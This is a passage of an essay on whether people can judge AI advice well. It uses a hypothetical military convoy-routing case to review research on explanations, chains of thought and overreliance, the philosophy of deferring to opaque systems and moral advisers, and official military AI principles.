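The groups did differ in how much evidence they required before accepting that a theme was present. All three groups with recommendations required less than the group without AI, and the drop was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. The group that only explored evidence did not differ significantly from the group without AI. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because it doesn't show up in accuracy scores. But participants' standards were strict to begin with, so recommendations moved them toward the middle. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse, as it does at the bridge. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the finding that expertise gave no protection applies to people who were better at the puzzles, not to professionals.

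*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested the simpler measure of putting the source documents next to the AI's claim. About two-thirds of participants opened all of them. When people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions. Participants chose what to open, so part of the difference may come from who opened the documents and for which claims. Evaluative AI itself is still at an early stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agenda for systems that would argue over competing hypotheses, not a system a headquarters could install.

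### Writing the conditions down

Before the trucks leave, Ferrer can write down what would reverse her decision. Petrov did not do this, and she doesn't need a new kind of system to do it. It will be harder afterward, because an officer who has just sent forty trucks the long way has a motive to explain away any sign that she was wrong.

The list has to include times, because the threshold changes as the convoy drives. If the trucks have driven *t* hours along the long road, turning back wastes those *t* hours, takes another *t* to return, and then adds the average delay on the short road. They should turn back only if 2 × *t* + 25 × *p* is less than the 10 hours that the detour adds. At the start, this gives the same 40% threshold as before. After two hours, the chance that the bridge is down must be below 24%, and after five hours, turning back saves no time even if the bridge is certain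 to be standing.

| News | Average delay by the short road from the start | Turn back if the news arrives within |
|---|---|---|
| The driver meant another crossing | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes |
| An engineer reports that the bridge is standing | 3.3 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Another convoy has just crossed the bridge | 0 hours | 5 hours |
| Flooding will lengthen the detour to 18 hours | 15 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

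(In the last row, the trucks compare turning back with a detour of 18 hours instead of 10.)

Each condition should be something a person could observe and report. "If the engineers report the bridge open to trucks before 0200" gives the officer on the night shift something specific to listen for, which "if the situation changes" does not. The list should also specify who can supply the news and whether one report is enough. For a far graver decision, Soviet planners required confirmed nuclear explosions, not just an alarm, before a launch order. For the convoy, a single radio call from an unknown voice should probably prompt a call to the engineers before anyone turns forty trucks around.

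Ferrer could ask a language model to suggest conditions she has missed, but she should work out the figures herself, since models often misjudge how large a change would reverse their answers. She also can't foresee everything. For example, her table has no row for the town no longer needing the supplies, in which case neither road is right. An officer who understands why each row is there has some chance of recognizing news that the table should have covered.

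## When an explanation gives confidence without understanding

Suppose the routing system starts adding a paragraph of reasons to each message. Moss reads that a radar image and a driver's report both suggest a fallen bridge, and that the detour takes less time on average than risking a wasted trip. The paragraph is clear, and he feels that he understands the detour. De Regt argued that this feeling does not guarantee understanding, and psychologists have a simple way to show how much the two can differ.

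*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people understood everyday things. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

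The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), movie plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Part of any drop in ratings can be a statistical artifact, because people who happen to rate themselves too high the first time will tend to give a more ordinary rating the second time. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes some of the general tendency of non-experts to overestimate themselves to this effect. But it should lower ratings for capitals about as much as ratings for zippers, so it doesn't easily explain why the illusion was larger for mechanisms.

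Knowing the names of a device's parts can feel like knowing how they work together. It is also hard to tell when one has understood enough, because no clear point marks when a person understands a zipper, whereas someone trying to name the capital of Peru knows at once whether they have an answer. Moss's paragraph names two parts, the image and the report. If a colleague asked him why it takes both to make the detour right, he might find that he can't say.

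### Feeling that one understands a machine

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied Rozenblit and Keil's method to explanations of software. Their participants, 107 online and 40 supervised on a video call, saw predictions of whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Colored cells showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. After exploring these explanations, participants described in writing how the software made its predictions, then took a test on what it would predict for new borrowers. Along the way, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

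| Time of the rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (no rating) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the software works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. So both groups had learned something, but less than they thought. The online group's final rating was even lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanations.

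Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, which spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with about 7 for the online group. Seeing which answers they had got wrong lowered the ratings in both groups. An officer who types a quick summary of the reasons into a log may therefore feel as sure as before, and may need to work through a problem with a known answer to find out what he has missed.

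Language models can now explain other AI systems' explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of what had influenced an AI system's predictions, with and without a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol describing the chart. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. The gains were largest for those who had seen the fewest such charts before. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it better, although the experiment could not establish this.

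Nobody in that experiment took a test, so the texts may have taught people a good deal or only made them feel that they understood more. Chromik and colleagues' online participants felt that they understood more after seeing explanations, until they saw their test results. If a feeling of understanding leads to trust, a mistaken feeling could lead to unwarranted trust.

Explanations don't always increase trust, though. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than language models, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They also describe a project in Vienna in which a tool gave residents detailed breakdowns of their carbon footprints. The breakdowns did little to change how residents felt about the tool. Residents trusted it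 mainly because they believed researchers had built it, rather than a company seeking profit.

A correlation between explanations and trust can't show whether the explanations are good. A good explanation of the detour should lower Ferrer's trust in the advice on the night it reveals that the driver meant another crossing. If explanations raised trust in sound advice and lowered it in bad advice by the same amount, they might show no correlation with trust.

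### Accepting good and bad advice alike

To find out whether explanations help people judge advice, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. Bansal and colleagues measured both in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including the incorrect ones.

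In the same year, Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before accepting advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, they report that such measures reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation, but that people disliked the designs that worked best. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the trade-off as less overreliance in exchange for more effort. Ferrer could choose a road before opening the message, but Moss would have to commit to an answer five times in ten minutes.

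In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. This fits the earlier calculation about overrides, in which an operator gains from disagreeing with a machine only if he can pick out its mistakes.

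Language models made the problem more pressing because they give reasons by default, and at any length. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people's estimates improved.

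Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, based on children's books of surprising facts. Each person saw right and wrong answers that were said to come from a language model. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Participants could then agree or disagree with each answer.

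| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

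Explanations also made people less curious. When a right answer came alone, people said they would ask a follow-up question 71% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. For wrong answers, the figure fell from 65% to 28%. An explanation can therefore keep people from asking a question that would have exposed a mistake.

Explanations can still raise people's scores. Suppose the model were right nine times in ten and people agreed with it at the rates in the table. They would get 63% of the answers right without explanations (0.9 × 67.2 + 0.1 × 21.8) and 72% with them. If they always agreed, they would get 90%. With a model this accurate, anything that made people agree more often would raise their scores, even a green light beside each answer. So if a headquarters finds that its officers do better with explanations, it can't conclude that they have become better at telling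 good advice from bad without checking how often they accept the bad advice.

### Reading the machine's reasoning

Many systems now display a chain of thought or a summary of it, though it is often unfaithful to how the system reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing it helps people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each.

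| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when it was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments for and against were least likely to accept wrong answers, which is encouraging for Miller's proposal to show evidence on both sides. But each percentage is based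 on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

The participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the chains of thought, the text the model had generated on the way to its answer. Yet a second model had written the one-sided arguments afterward and had played no part in producing the answers. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a chain of thought helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful. But they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful, 56% of the time compared with 67%.

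A reader who cannot solve a problem might still notice bad reasoning about it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting flaws in chains of thought about moral questions. Each of 800 people saw one scenario with a picture, a model's reasoning and its verdict, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69% of the chains that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details, 39% of those that skipped an important step and 15.5% of those with no planted flaw.

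At these rates, a reader learns little by finding nothing wrong with an explanation. Suppose one explanation in ten leaves out something important. A reader misses 60.6% of such omissions and finds no fault in 84.5% of sound explanations, a likelihood ratio of about 0.72. Finding no fault therefore lowers the chance of an omission only from 10% to about 7%. The same calculation for contradictions gives 4%. Moss will probably notice if a message gives the detour as 10 hours in one line and 16 in another. But his finding the message convincing is very weak evidence that it hasn't left out something important, such as the fact that the long road floods.

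Ordinary readers may miss more flaws than Park and colleagues' participants, who were asked directly about errors. Some participants, though, may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious for its omission to count as an error. Those who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Omissions were also the most common flaw in untampered reasoning from six current models.

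People also reported errors in a smaller share of confidently worded chains (41%) than of chains hedged with words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50%). They said they trusted the system about equally in both cases. These figures appear to include chains without errors, so part of the difference may have come from fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was most pronounced for omissions.

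Another AI model could do the checking, but models also have trouble finding omissions. With a generic prompt, a model caught 31% of them and raised false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. With a prompt that listed error types, it caught 79% with no more false alarms. With a prompt that asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50% of the sound chains. A warning was therefore about 1.6 times as likely for a chain with an omission as for a sound one with the generic prompt, 4 times with the list, and 1.8 times with the question about omissions. Listing the kinds of error to look for helps an operator, but asking specifically about omissions produces more warnings, each of which is weaker evidence of an omission.

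### The case against showing reasons

Lack and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than flaws in particular explanations. A chain of thought contains phrases that people use when they think aloud, such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which encourage readers to see the system as something that reasons. This alone doesn't make people defer to it, since most people believe their neighbors can reason but wouldn't let them calculate a drug dose. But many people also see machines as precise and objective, and have heard that AI outperforms experts. A system that seems to combine a person's understanding with a machine's precision looks like an authority, and people then replace their own judgment with its output.

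People also extend their trust in a model to tasks on which no one has tested it. If a model detects pneumonia well on chest scans, a doctor may assume that it diagnoses well in general, even for rare diseases that it has hardly encountered. Lack and colleagues call this a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. They think that human-sounding reasons encourage it, because a person who can do one such task usually has abilities that carry over to others. An officer who reads a sensible account of the bridge might likewise trust the same model to plan an ambush.

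Lack and colleagues cite a study of clinicians in which some explanations contradicted known medical facts. Some participants said, "the model must know something I don't", instead of rejecting the advice. Lack and colleagues add that faithful explanations would not solve this, because people might still accept a wrong answer after seeing a faithful account of how the model reached it. Good medical judgment also has to use more than one source.

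Lack and colleagues want people to base their trust in AI systems on evidence from trials instead of reasons, and on knowledge of the kinds of cases in which each system tends to fail. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good studies show that they help a certain kind of patient.

This is sound advice about whether to adopt a system, but it gives the operator little help in judging a particular case. A doctor who relies on a drug trial still checks whether the patient is allergic to the drug. To check the recommendation in a similar way, Ferrer has to know that it depends on a driver's report and which crossing the driver meant. If the headquarters removes all reasons from the screen, she won't be persuaded by nonsense, but she will be no better informed than Moss.

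The objection is much more convincing against some kinds of reasons than others. "After weighing the evidence, I am confident that the bridge is impassable" sounds carefully considered but gives the reader nothing to check. If the reason is "Driver's report at 1410, crossing at kilometer 62", anyone with a map can check whether it refers to the right bridge, even though it shows little sign of careful thought.

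### Reasons that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the way out. When a maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), Fok and Weld conclude from research on AI advice that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone, because most explanations don't let a person verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze is an exception, since anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall.

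In 18 of the 90 earlier cases, the driver had been talking about a different bridge, and the short road was better by an average of 1.7 hours. Finding the mistake therefore saves an average of 20 minutes per convoy across all 90. If Ferrer has to spend an hour tracking down a driver whose name she doesn't know while the trucks wait, she does better to accept the 60%. If the message gives the crossing he reported, she can compare it with her map in a minute, so checking is worthwhile every time.

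So an officer who accepts advice without checking it is not necessarily careless. She may be right that checking takes too much effort. A better message could change that, but only if it makes the parts that matter easy to check. She can verify the multiplication and the comparison of delays in seconds, but nobody at a desk can confirm that images like this one are 4.5 times as common over fallen bridges. She needs test results for that figure, and a fluent paragraph about radar would not replace them.

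One wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' study was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so about half of South Americans live there. A reader can catch this contradiction without knowing anything about South America. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself like this than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

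Explanations can also make people less inclined to check, as the fall in follow-up questions suggests. They help if they make checking easy enough that people do it anyway. Kim and colleagues' participants had to follow links to read the sources, and they clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. Sources can also reassure people who never open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly.

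In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open two documents on which the verdict was based, on the same screen as the verdict. One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

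People who received an explanation were less likely to open all the documents (57% and 55% in the two groups with explanations, compared with 83% without one). They did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often (39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, compared with 36% without an explanation). The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without measurable harm. Some participants said that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them find errors in the AI's logic.

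Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence protected people from relying too much on the AI. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every group had access. Participants who doubted a verdict could also choose more research without penalty, whereas an officer who orders more research keeps forty trucks waiting. Participants couldn't see who had written the documents, and some took statistics as a sign of a good source, so evidence can also give false confidence.

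### What crowdworkers can show about officers

Most of these people were paid volunteers who had never done the task and would lose little or nothing if they were wrong. An officer responsible for forty trucks has far more reason to spend ten minutes checking an answer than someone who stands to lose 25 cents, but may have less time. Experiments like these therefore can't predict how often officers will accept bad advice.

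The researchers also chose tasks that participants could not do alone. This helps isolate the effect of an explanation, but it removes the knowledge that an experienced planner would use to judge the explanation. Lack and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations led laypeople to follow the AI too readily, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. West Point cadets also switched to wrong AI answers less often than civilians did. But the clinicians who thought the model must know something they didn't were professionals too, and researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices.

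Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong, and someone who knows or suspects this will read its reasons more suspiciously than an officer whose system is right 95% of the time. After months of good advice, the officer may stop reading the reasons. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens then. Few of the participants learned from their mistakes, because they seldom found out which answers were wrong. Officers could do better, but only if their headquarters tells them how each case turned out.

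The experiments are better evidence about explanations than about officers. Longer texts made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident, although length did not indicate whether the answer was right. An officer may resist such influences better, but she has no reason to assume that they don't affect her. The experiments also show that asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to judge it, since Palod and colleagues' participants gave their highest ratings to arguments written after the fact.

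A headquarters can run a more relevant test with its own officers. It would use past cases with known outcomes, include enough bad recommendations for a meaningful comparison, and give half the officers the system's advice with explanations and the other half the advice alone. The officers should work under their usual time pressure, with the same maps and radios. If those with explanations accept more of the good advice and just as much of the bad, the explanations may have made them more willing to agree without making them better at spotting mistakes. The headquarters could then try replacing the paragraph of reasons with the driver's name, the time of his report and the crossing he meant.

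## Deciding what to do when understanding falls short

An officer will sometimes not understand a recommendation well enough to judge it, even with the driver's name and the crossing on her screen. She may have too little time or lack the background, or the system may weigh thousands of signals in a way nobody can put into words. She still has to act, and some philosophers think that in many such cases she can simply follow the machine's recommendation.

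### The case that warranted trust is enough

Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have always used some treatments without fully understanding how they work. They had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and prescribed it for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They also had good evidence that lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder, though they still don't fully know why it does.

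London adds that medicine has done harm by trusting explanations more than results. For example, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them. But in the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

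London wants developers to show that a system is accurate for a defined use, but he doesn't think they should have to make it explainable if that would make it less accurate. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time and an explainable one 90%, choosing the explainable one means 50 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases, unless its users catch them.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a theory to support this position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that a person may believe a system's result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Evidence of reliability includes checks that the software calculates what its designers intended and that its results match the world. It also includes the system's history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts in the field. An officer could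 have all of this evidence for a routing system that nobody can explain.

Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable result justifies a doctor in believing it, but they don't say she should then do what the machine advises. She still has to deliberate about what to do for the patient. This fits the earlier distinction between accepting that the bridge is probably down and accepting the detour.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) go further in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, arguing that people will sometimes have to trust because explanation fails. They treat what an explainer knows as a network of concepts. To explain something new, the explainer tries one concept at a time until they find one the listener already has, then builds from there. If the explainer has *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the listener, this search takes *N* ÷ (*K* + 1) attempts on average. With 300 concepts,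 that is 100 attempts if they share 2 and 10 if they share 29.

Neither party knows how much they share, and a failed explanation suggests that it is less than they hoped. Suppose they start out considering every amount of overlap equally likely. The chance that the next attempt will work is then one in two, falling to one in three after one failure and one in four after two. If the time an attempt takes is worth a tenth as much as a successful explanation, they have nothing to gain on average from another attempt after eight failures. It is then rational to stop, even though the ninth might have worked and both may be honest, well motivated and clear.

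The model shows that explanation can fail, not that it usually will. In the model, the listener can't tell the explainer what she already knows, whereas Ferrer can tell a language model that she understands bridges but not radar. She also shares a lot of background knowledge with anyone who tries to explain a convoy route. The argument is more convincing for the inner workings of a neural network, where there is little shared background.

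Truong and colleagues call trust an "inferior substitute" for explanation, because people who merely trust what they hear can't adapt it to a new case or pass it on properly. They also worry that people can come to trust a language model because of its fluent but spurious explanations, and will then ask for fewer explanations. They advise building a verifiable record of reliability in each domain, which is close to London's advice.

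### Rare cases, changed conditions and enemies

A system's good record mostly reflects how it handles common cases. Suppose one bridge in 1,000 is a drawbridge that looks broken on radar when it is raised, and the system always reports it as broken. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen bridges has a 37% chance of including no such bridge. If it includes one, the mistake lowers the system's score by only 0.1 percentage points. A system can therefore have an excellent score and still be certain to give the wrong answer to an officer whose convoy has to cross a raised drawbridge.

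Drug trials have the same weakness, and doctors partly make up for it with their understanding of the body. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the blood will lower the dose for a patient with failing kidneys, even if the trial excluded such patients. Some medical treatments work for unknown reasons, but they are used under the supervision of people who know a lot about the body.

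Conditions can also change because people start to follow the system. Rich Caruana and colleagues described such a case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to send them home, they would have lost the care that made the prediction accurate. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

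A defender of London's view can reply that a proper trial would have tested the policy of sending patients home, not predictions about old records. Such a trial would have revealed the mistake, but only because patients died. Someone who understood why the asthma patients had done well could have found it without a trial.

In war, an opponent deliberately looks for a system's mistakes, whereas bacteria adapt to antibiotics without intending to. If an enemy fakes enough drivers' radio calls to make reports of a collapse as common at standing bridges as at fallen ones, the reports carry no information, but the routing system will still give a 60% chance of a fallen bridge when the right figure is 33%. An enemy can also exploit correct advice by mining the long road once he notices that every convoy takes it when a bridge is in doubt. Tests on past convoys would not reveal either danger, because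 nobody was trying to cause errors at the time.

So someone has to understand the system and the situation well enough to notice when the system's track record no longer applies. That person could be a tester or an intelligence analyst. It doesn't have to be the officer who receives the message, unless something about her decision requires her to understand it herself.

### Whether moral decisions are different

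Alison Hills thinks moral decisions do require this. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has just realized that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend with good judgment, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Suppose the friend is right and Eleanor gives up meat.

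Hills thinks Eleanor does the right thing but does not act well. To act well, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If eating meat is wrong, the reasons concern animals, not her friend's opinion. Eleanor can't respond to reasons she doesn't grasp. She would need moral understanding, which Hills describes as the same abilities as before, applied to moral reasons. Eleanor would have to be able to explain why eating meat is wrong and work out what follows for, say, leather shoes.

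Sarah McGrath presents moral deference as a puzzle. People defer about medicine and weather all the time. If moral questions have right answers, and some people are better at finding them, deferring to those people should be just as sensible. Yet it seems odd for someone to say that eating meat is wrong, have no idea why, and cite a reliable friend. McGrath is interested in *pure* moral deference, where the friend supplies no facts that the person lacked. If the friend had described conditions on farms, nobody would find it odd for the person to change their mind.

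Part of the answer may be that moral experts are hard to identify. McGrath points out that anyone can check a forecaster's record against the weather, but that no comparable independent check exists for a moral adviser. People have to use their own moral judgment to decide whether the adviser has usually been right.

Paulina Sliwa doubts that moral deference is a problem. People often ask a friend what they ought to do when they are too angry or too closely involved to trust their own judgment, and this seems wise. In her view, some examples of deference sound bad because the people in them lack moral knowledge that any adult should have. Someone who needs a friend to tell him that cruelty is wrong had a serious failing before he asked. Sliwa also argues that an action can deserve moral credit if the person does it because they know it is right, even if they learned that from someone else.

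In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues for deferring when it reduces the risk of wronging others. He imagines having to decide whether to support a war. He has often thought a war justified at the start, while his friend Alon disagreed, and a few years later has come to see that Alon was right. Now they disagree again. If Enoch follows his own judgment, he accepts a greater risk of helping to wrong a great many people. He would be putting himself ahead of them if he refused to defer for the sake of his own moral achievement. Enoch allows that a person who defers lacks something valuable, but thinks this matters less than the harm.

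Hills and Enoch partly answer different questions. Hills asks what makes an action admirable, and Enoch asks what a person should do when others may suffer from a mistake. For an officer with civilians near a target, Enoch's question takes priority. But Enoch's argument depends on good evidence that the adviser judges better than he does, and he could recognize Alon's record only because he later understood what Alon had seen.

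It would be hard to get the same evidence about a machine. A headquarters could compare a system's moral verdicts with those of experienced military lawyers on past cases. Agreement would be evidence if the new case resembled the old ones, but it would show how well the system predicts the lawyers' verdicts, including any mistakes they share.

### Advice on using force

Suppose a system recommends a strike on a truck beside a market. It gives an 80% chance that the truck carries an antiaircraft missile launcher, estimates that the strike would kill two civilians on average, and rates the attack necessary and proportionate. The 80% chance and the casualty estimate are factual claims. As with a bridge, the commander can defer to the system on both if she has relevant test records and nothing important has changed.

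The ratings are moral and legal judgments. *Necessity* limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and many ethicists also require that no less harmful method would work as well. *Proportionality* concerns harm to civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks in which the expected harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a rule of proportionality. Later observation cannot settle whether two deaths were excessive the way drone footage can settle whether a bridge was standing.

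On Hills's view, a commander who orders the strike because the screen displays "proportionate" does not act well, even if the rating is correct. Sliwa and Enoch could accept her deference if she knew the system to be a better judge than she is. Even if they are right, a practical difficulty remains. Suppose the launcher mattered mainly because it threatened a helicopter flight planned for the next morning, and headquarters canceled the flight an hour ago. A commander who understands the rating will see that much of the military advantage has gone and that two deaths may now be excessive, but one who merely accepted the rating has no reason to reconsider it.

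The factual part can also hide moral choices. An average of two deaths may mean that two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 2% chance of killing a hundred. A commander might judge these very differently, and she can't tell from the average which one she faces. Somebody also decided whom the software counts as a civilian, and what level of confidence about the truck it requires before recommending a strike. She has to know about these decisions to separate the facts from the judgments.

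Enoch's argument from risk supports deferring to advice against a strike more than deferring to advice to attack. If a legal adviser with a good record considers a strike excessive and the commander can't see why, deferring to him protects civilians, though it may endanger her own soldiers. If he advises an attack and she can't see why it is justified, deferring to him puts civilians at risk based on a judgment she can't defend.

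A commander can understand the moral reasons and still be wrong about the facts. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that a person should make the lethal decision because AI "computes; it does not judge". His case is better evidence for using AI to check the facts than for leaving the decision to a person, since the person who decided got it wrong.

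### What official texts require

Governments have written down what they expect of people who use military AI. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, includes "understanding" among its five ethical principles. The Pentagon had announced five principles on February 24, 2020, including that AI should be "traceable", according to Route Fifty's *Pentagon outlines AI ethics principles* (2020). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs American weapons with autonomous functions. NATO adopted six principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

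The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have spent years drafting a text on autonomous weapons. President Trump signed the most recent American order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, in June 2026.

| Text | Key wording | Who must understand or judge |
|---|---|---|
| British principle of understanding | Systems "and their outputs, must be appropriately understood" | "Relevant individuals" |
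| US principle of traceability | "An appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | "Relevant personnel" |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Commanders and operators |
| NATO principle of explainability and traceability | Applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Nobody named |
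| CCW draft, as of 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The people who use the weapon |
| NSPM-11 | AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Nobody named |

Five of the six use some form of the word "appropriate", so whoever applies the text decides how much understanding or judgment is required. They differ more in what a person has to understand. The British principle is the only one that explicitly covers outputs, so it comes closest to requiring someone to understand why tonight's convoy should take the detour. The accompanying guidance allows the level of understanding to vary with a person's role. It also allows for systems that are hard to explain fully, as long as those responsible can audit either the system or its outputs.

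The American principle of traceability concerns the technology and how people developed it. An engineer with good documentation could satisfy it without knowing anything about the driver's report, while Ferrer, who knows about the report but not the software, might fail to. NATO's wording requires systems to be understandable, without specifying to whom.

Directive 3000.09 combines the two approaches. It requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and training that teaches operators what a weapon can and can't do. It relies on testing to assess the weapon's performance. The tests have to give "sufficient confidence" and cover "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That answers part of the objection about enemies, at least on paper. But the Department of Defense does not define an appropriate level of judgment. American diplomats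 told other CCW parties in 2018 that judgment over the use of force need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it by deciding when and where to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

NSPM-11 favors trust most strongly. The White House memorandum defines each of its four desired properties as a quality of a system or something people can do to it, and none of the definitions includes understanding an output. Controllability, for example, means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The memorandum does order a training curriculum that covers the limits of AI, and it holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties.

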